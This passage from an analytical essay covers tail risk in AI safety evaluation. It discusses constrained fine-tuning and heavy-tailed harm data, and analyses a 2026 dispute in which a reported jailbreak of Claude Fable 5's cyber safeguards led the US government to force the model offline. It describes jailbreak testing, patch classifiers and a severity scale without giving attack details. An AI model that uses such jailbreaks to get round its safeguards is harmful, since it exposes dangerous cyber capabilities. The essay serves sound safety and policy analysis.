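Developers can also limit the tail during training. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, studied fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a new task and can weaken its safety training. They measured the drop in the model's log-probability for each answer in a set of safe answers, and called this drop "degradation". Average degradation can stay under a limit even when some examples degrade badly. If 5% of examples degrade by 1 and the rest don't change, the average is 0.05.

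They instead use a chance constraint, which limits how often a bad outcome may occur. In this case, at most 5% of examples may degrade by more than 0.1. On its own, this resembles VaR, since degradations of 0.11 and 5 each count as one violation.

Training needs a smoother version of the rule, however, and theirs is stricter. For degradation $\Delta$, it requires the average of $\max(1+10(\Delta-0.1),0)$ to be at most 0.05. The expression inside simplifies to $10\Delta$, so the rule limits average degradation to 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. Setting $t=0$ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula shows that the CVaR at 95% is then at most $0.005/0.05=0.1$. An average can therefore control a tail if the limit is tight enough and gains on some examples can't cancel losses on others. (Training on small random batches means that the limit holds only approximately.)

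In one test, half of the fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5 4B was harmful. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 35.0% of the test prompts. The rate rose to 54.6% after ordinary fine-tuning but was 34.0% after fine-tuning with the constrained method. Tail results were less consistent. On Qwen 3.5 9B, the constrained method left the share of harmful answers about the same, but the 90th percentile of the harm score rose from 0.781 to 0.836. The constraint applies to a fixed set of safe answers, so it doesn't directly limit the worst new answers the model writes.

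*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model to work at a range of CVaR levels. A developer could average over only the very worst answers for medical advice and over a larger fraction of answers for casual conversation, where too much caution makes the model less useful.

### How heavy the tails of real harms are

Researchers usually estimate a tail index from the largest events on record. The Hill estimator takes the $k$ largest, $X_1\ge\dots\ge X_k$, and calculates

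$$\hat\alpha=\left(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{X_j}{X_k}\right)^{-1}$$

If the five largest losses were $100 million, $40 million, $20 million, $12 million and $10 million, the estimate would be 1.1, which implies a finite mean. If the largest loss were $1 billion, the estimate would be 0.7, which implies an infinite mean. Because one event can change the result this much, real studies need many more than five losses.

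The table shows estimates from other fields. The range for financial returns comes from *COVID-19* (2020), a study of tail risk in the pandemic, and the others come from Chen and Wang's survey.

| Harm | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|
| Financial returns in developed economies | 2 to 4 |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | about 0.85 |
| Losses from cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
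| Losses from nuclear accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |

Cyber losses are probably the most relevant of these to current AI systems. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found indices below 1 in losses from 2008 to 2020, broadly across business sectors, and suggested that this could make cyber risk uninsurable. In 2007, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch estimated an index of about 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks. A Pareto distribution with that index has a finite mean, and the worst thousandth of events accounts for about 14% of its expected harm.

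Researchers have debated the evidence on epidemics in more detail. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail index of about 0.6, which would make the mean infinite if there were no limit on deaths.

No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so they capped the death toll at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion. They stretched the scale so that the cap moved to infinity while much smaller tolls hardly changed, fitted a heavy tail to the stretched data, and converted the result back. This gave an expected toll of 20.1 million for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people. By this estimate, the plain average of those epidemics, 13.9 million, was about 30% too low.

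Only about 25 epidemics were above that threshold, so the estimate is uncertain. The range within two standard errors of the estimated index is roughly 0.4 to 1.7, which includes values that imply a finite mean. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) also showed that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits the data almost as well. Sample averages from a log-normal distribution can converge so slowly that a test for an infinite mean gives a false positive.

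Whether a tail is power-law or log-normal may matter less than it seems. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) calculated the expected final death toll of COVID-19 when about a million people had died. The result was infinite with a power-law tail and about 109 million with a log-normal one. The paper presents the calculation as a mathematical exercise and calls the second figure exaggeratedly large, and the official count has since stayed far below it. But even with a log-normal tail, the extremes aren't safe to ignore, and a sample of ordinary epidemics would be a poor guide to the expected toll.

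None of these figures measures harm from AI misuse. Most of the epidemics were natural, and an engineered one might spread differently. Many of the cyber incidents happened before capable AI systems existed. The harm that a system adds could have a lighter tail than total harm if the system mainly helps with small frauds, or a heavier one if it mainly helps with rare attacks that only experts could manage before. Past data makes a heavy tail a reasonable starting assumption for cyberattacks and pandemics, but it doesn't provide a tail index for a developer to use in a formula.

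### A tail in scores and a tail in harm

Red teams usually have judge scores rather than losses, and the two can have very different tails. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, gives an example from epidemics, where the growth rate has a thin tail but the number of deaths has a very heavy one. Deaths grow exponentially with the rate, so modest differences in the rate produce enormous differences in deaths.

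Judge scores could work the same way. Suppose each extra point on a severity scale makes answers $r$ times rarer and the harm from them $m$ times greater. The harm then has a Pareto tail with index

$$\alpha=\frac{\log r}{\log m}$$

If each additional point on the score makes answers 100 times rarer and ten times as harmful, the index is 2 and the mean harm is finite. If answers become only ten times rarer with each point and harm still grows tenfold, the index is 1 and the mean is infinite. A red team can estimate the rarity factor $r$ by counting scores, but the harm factor $m$ depends on how much harm the answers cause in the world.

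A formula can also create a long tail from scores that have an upper limit. In SHARP's log-risk, raising one score from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.9. The log-risk of the worst prompts therefore depends heavily on tiny differences near the top of the judges' scales. A CVaR of 8 doesn't mean four times as much damage as a CVaR of 2. SHARP states that its scores don't estimate rates of real-world harm and only support comparisons under the same test conditions.

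### Data that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a register of incidents in which AI contributed to harm, with the losses from each in money, injuries or deaths. It would need to include small incidents as well as those that make the news. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) compares types of cyberattack by their tail index, and researchers could do the same for attacks with and without AI help. A lower index with AI would suggest that AI makes the worst attacks relatively more common.

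The register would have to be large. The standard error of the Hill estimator is about $\alpha/\sqrt{k}$, so distinguishing a tail index of 1 from one of 1.1 takes about 380 tail events. If the tail is the worst 5% of incidents, the register needs about 7,700 incidents. Nobody should wait for thousands of AI-assisted attacks before deciding how to gate a release. Insurance claims and earlier cyber incidents could provide a provisional estimate of the index.

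Developers could also check how judge scores relate to harm. For past incidents where investigators recovered the AI's answers, judges could score those answers without knowing what followed, and researchers could compare the scores with the losses. For harms that haven't happened, experts could estimate the damage and the largest plausible loss from a sample of answers at each score. If each extra point meant about twice the harm, and high scores became rare much faster than that, an ordinary severity-weighted average would be adequate. If each extra point meant ten times the harm, and each higher score was only a few times rarer than the one below it, the average would depend mostly on answers the red team had never seen.

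## Whether one narrow success should stop a release

If a few answers could do most of the harm, someone has to decide how to respond to a jailbreak that works but has so far produced only minor results. The US government and Anthropic disagreed about such a case in June 2026. One reported jailbreak led the government to force Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline three days after launch. According to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026), this appears to be the first time the government has forced a commercial AI product offline.

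### From launch to return

Anthropic launched Fable and Mythos on June 9. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, only to trusted organisations. It did the same with the later 5.2 versions.

The test results at launch were mostly clean. SC Media reported that a private bug bounty produced no jailbreaks in 2,000 submissions, and that an outside tester had no success with 30 publicly known techniques on single-message requests. But the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for the launch version, so a rule that blocked release after any success would have stopped Fable before June 9.

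On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Accounts of the next day differ. An official said the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat.

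That afternoon, the government put both models under export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The order covered every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to the models.

Talks lasted two weeks. On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to a limited group. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the group consisted of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned on July 1 with a new classifier that, Anthropic says, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

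### Anthropic's case

On the day of the order, Anthropic set out its position in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It thinks perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any developer at present, so it had tried to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and to catch successful ones through monitoring. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had joined Anthropic's own teams in thousands of hours of testing, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

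Anthropic also argued that the reported jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The demonstration it reviewed revealed a few minor flaws that were already public, and other available models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

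Anthropic attributes this result to how it sets its classifiers, which block many requests that are probably harmless so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. In Anthropic's view, the jailbreak unlocked requests within this safety margin but not the dangerous tasks the classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic said that if regulators recalled models over such findings, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers.

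Many security professionals agreed. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes an open letter in which nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse the order. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and said the prompts supported defensive work. She added that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. However, Anthropic had given her the report, so she wasn't a reviewer both sides had chosen.

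### The government's case

The fullest public account of the government's position is a June 13 post on X by David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said a trusted partner had broken the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks said the government then acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

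Sacks also pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He argued that this makes it hard to call a way around the safeguards anything but serious.

This also answers the comparison with other models. An administration official told Axios that those models aren't national security threats because they fall short of the level Mythos set. On this view, a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 exposes only what GPT-5.5 can do, but a jailbreak of Fable might expose much more, even if the first people to use it found only minor flaws. Researchers who get past a safeguard and stop after an easy task haven't shown that the jailbreak would fail on harder ones.

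Another source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

### What a narrow success says about the rest

Anthropic judged the jailbreak by its breadth and by the harm it added to what attackers could already do, while the government judged it by the capability behind the safeguards. They could agree about everything in Amazon's report and still disagree about what to do, because they differed on how much can be inferred from a minor breach about the chance of a serious one.

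The likelihood ratio that Kaur uses for clean results can express this. Suppose the odds before the report were 1 to 1,000 that Fable's safeguards would also fail on the most dangerous tasks, and that leaving an unsafe model available is 100 times as bad as withdrawing a safe one. The model should then be withdrawn once the odds exceed 10 to 1,000.

If a minor breach in the first week was 99% likely with unsound safeguards and 90% likely with sound ones, a report of one raises the odds that the safeguards are unsound from 1:1,000 to only 1.1:1,000, and Fable should stay available. If those chances were 90% and 5%, the odds rise to 18:1,000, and Fable should be withdrawn.

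A wide safety margin makes the first pair of numbers more plausible, because it makes minor breaches common even if the dangerous tasks are well protected. But the absence of a jailbreak in 2,000 bounty submissions suggests that breaches were rare, unless the bounty counted only serious ones.

Sacks's rule is also milder than the one Anthropic objected to. Under "fix it or withdraw it", a narrow success takes a model offline only if the developer can't or won't repair the flaw. Whether that would halt the industry depends on how often people find jailbreaks and how long repairs take. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days. If each jailbreak took a model offline for 18 days, and people found one after every 30 days of service on average, the model would be available $30/48$, or about 63%, of the time. With a jailbreak for every seven days of service, it would be available 28% of the time. With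 one-day repairs, those figures would be 97% and 88%.

### What the five views would have advised

None of the five views treats one success as an automatic reason to withdraw a model, but they ask for different evidence.

| View | What it would examine | Advice on the public facts |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | The share of Amazon's attempts that succeeded | Leave Fable up, since one success without a denominator gives no rate |
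| Success after many attempts | Whether repeated use of the technique achieves a dangerous goal | Test this at once and patch meanwhile |
| Breadth of harm unlocked | How many dangerous tasks one method unlocks | Leave Fable up, since nobody had found a universal jailbreak |
| Forecast at deployment scale | How often grave failures would occur across all users | Patch quickly and collect more data |
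| Severity-weighted expected harm | The harm added beyond what other public models allow | Leave Fable up if Anthropic's comparison holds on harder tasks, otherwise withdraw it |

The breadth view is on its weakest ground here, because a skilled hacker may need only one new vulnerability in widely used software.

The forecasting view rests on very little data. If reports arrive at random, one report in three days is consistent with any rate from one every four months to nearly two a day. The forecast that matters is for grave jailbreaks, and there was no public example of one.

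The expected-harm view comes closest to describing the dispute, because under it, the right decision depends on whether the technique worked on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. If it didn't, the added harm was close to zero and the withdrawal did damage for little benefit. If it did, even a small chance of a very harmful attack could outweigh the benefits of leaving Fable up.

### What "over 99%" leaves open

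The 99% figure is an average success rate for one technique against one defence. It shows that the patch works on the attack Anthropic built it to stop. Even that claim depends on the number of trials, which Anthropic hasn't published. If the classifier had missed two of 500 attempts, it would have blocked 99.6% of them, but the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would still be about 1.25%.

The figure also doesn't show how the misses are distributed. If they are random, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually get through on any task, but if they are confined to the same few tasks, retrying won't help with the rest. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, in which case the misses matter less.

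A bigger gap is that attackers can change the technique, and the 99% doesn't cover variations. A classifier trained on one reported method may do much worse against a variation, and tests on agents by CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, showed how much new attacks can raise the success rate. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is broader evidence than the 99%, but it applies equally to the version the government had forced offline.

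When the patch's classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so a user might still get much the same answer. The patch is of little use if the aim was to keep those flaws secret, but it makes sense if the aim was to keep people away from Fable's stronger capabilities.

Anthropic describes the behaviour the patch blocks as ordinary defensive work, so the company accepted the extra false alarms mainly to settle the dispute and widen its safety margin.

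### A scale for jailbreak severity

The two sides had no common way to grade the finding. After Fable's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up scores on four questions:

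- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of it?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", scoring stops and the finding is graded CJS-0. If Anthropic's account is correct, Amazon's jailbreak would get that grade. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

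Adding the scores can understate narrow but grave findings. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on each question. Anthropic's draft therefore treats the total as a minimum. Assessors can raise the level if a single output is severe enough, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, so one success can justify an urgent response even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

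The scale doesn't resolve the government's main concern, because it measures the capability a jailbreak already provides, while Sacks was worried about what it might provide next. An assessor who tests a jailbreak only on easy tasks could record no gain in capability even if it would also work on hard ones. A score of zero should therefore require tests on tasks that other models can't do. It would also help if someone other than the developer assigned the score, since Anthropic helped write a scale on which its own disputed case scores zero.

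### Blocking, patching and restricting

Anthropic and the government argued mostly about whether Fable should be available, but there were other options. A developer can block a release before launch, patch a model while people use it, withdraw it until a patch is ready, or restrict access to trusted users.

To compare patching a live model with withdrawing it, let $h$ be the expected harm per day from leaving the flaw open, $b$ the benefit per day from keeping the model up, $t$ the number of days a repair takes, and $F$ the one-off cost of a sudden withdrawal. Withdrawal is better when

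$$(h-b)\,t>F$$

Suppose the model provides $10 million of benefit a day and a sudden withdrawal costs $50 million. If the flaw creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of an attack that costs $50 billion, $h$ is $5 million and the model should stay up however long the repair takes. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, $h$ is $50 million. The developer should leave the model up during a one-day repair, because the net loss of $40 million is less than $F$, but withdraw it during an 18-day one.

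Before launch, $F$ is close to zero because nobody depends on the model yet. The same finding can therefore justify delaying a release without justifying a withdrawal afterwards. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), after Fable was withdrawn, developers found automated work stopped partway through, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

Restricting access can be better than either a full release or no release if trusted users account for much of the benefit and little of the risk. In the example with $50 million of daily harm, suppose limiting access to vetted organisations keeps 30% of the benefit and 1% of the harm. The model then provides a net benefit of $2.5 million a day, compared with zero if nobody can use it. The government reached a similar arrangement on June 26, when Mythos came back for selected organisations while Fable was still offline.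 Mythos had fewer safeguards but returned first because selecting its users substituted for the missing filters.

A developer can restrict access to a group only if it knows who its users are. The June 12 order was formally a restriction on foreign nationals, and it became a complete withdrawal only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. A developer that sets up identity checks before launch could restrict access in an emergency instead of withdrawing the model completely. The drawback is that people outside the permitted group lose access. OpenAI, which began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, wrote in a blog post quoted by Axios that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them.

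All of this assumes that the developer can reverse the release. Anthropic hosts Fable on servers it controls, so users lost access within about five hours of the government's letter. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so any flaw that would justify withdrawal has to block the release.

Patching also can't undo harm that has already happened. An attacker who found a valuable vulnerability on June 10 would still have had it on July 1. A quick repair is therefore weak protection when one answer is enough to cause harm. Anthropic has promised to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock, and says it will start deploying mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class.

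### The facts that would decide the case

The most important unknown is how well the original jailbreak works on harder problems. Testers could choose software flaws that Mythos 5 can find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 can't, then try the jailbreak several hundred times on each flaw with the June 9 version of Fable. If it never worked, Anthropic was right that a patch was enough. If it worked on even one serious flaw, the government was right to demand a repair or a withdrawal, although it could still have given the company more than 90 minutes. Both sides may already know the answer, since they spent two weeks reviewing the evidence together.

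Amazon's full report would show how many attempts its researchers made and whether they tried anything more dangerous. Knowing what the other companies told officials would also help. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, but if those companies had found different ones, the case for a wider weakness would be stronger.

Anthropic could check its logs to see whether anyone else used the technique. The company keeps Fable data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it could have searched all the traffic from the three days before the withdrawal. Finding real attacks would greatly raise the estimate of $h$, and finding none would lower it if the search could recognise variations of the technique.

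The government may also have had reasons unrelated to Amazon's report. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was well founded, it would help explain why the order covered Mythos, which was never open to the public. The dispute over narrow jailbreaks would then only partly explain the order.

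Finally, nobody has published the standard that Fable had to meet to return. While it was offline, Willison quoted an Axios report in which a source said an "attitude fix" might do if it wasn't feasible to make the models impossible to jailbreak. The Commerce Secretary's letter of June 26 mentioned both progress on the risks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. If the new classifier was decisive, other developers need to know what block rate and what range of attacks would satisfy the government. But a better red-team result might not have brought Fable back any sooner if the decision depended on the commitments.
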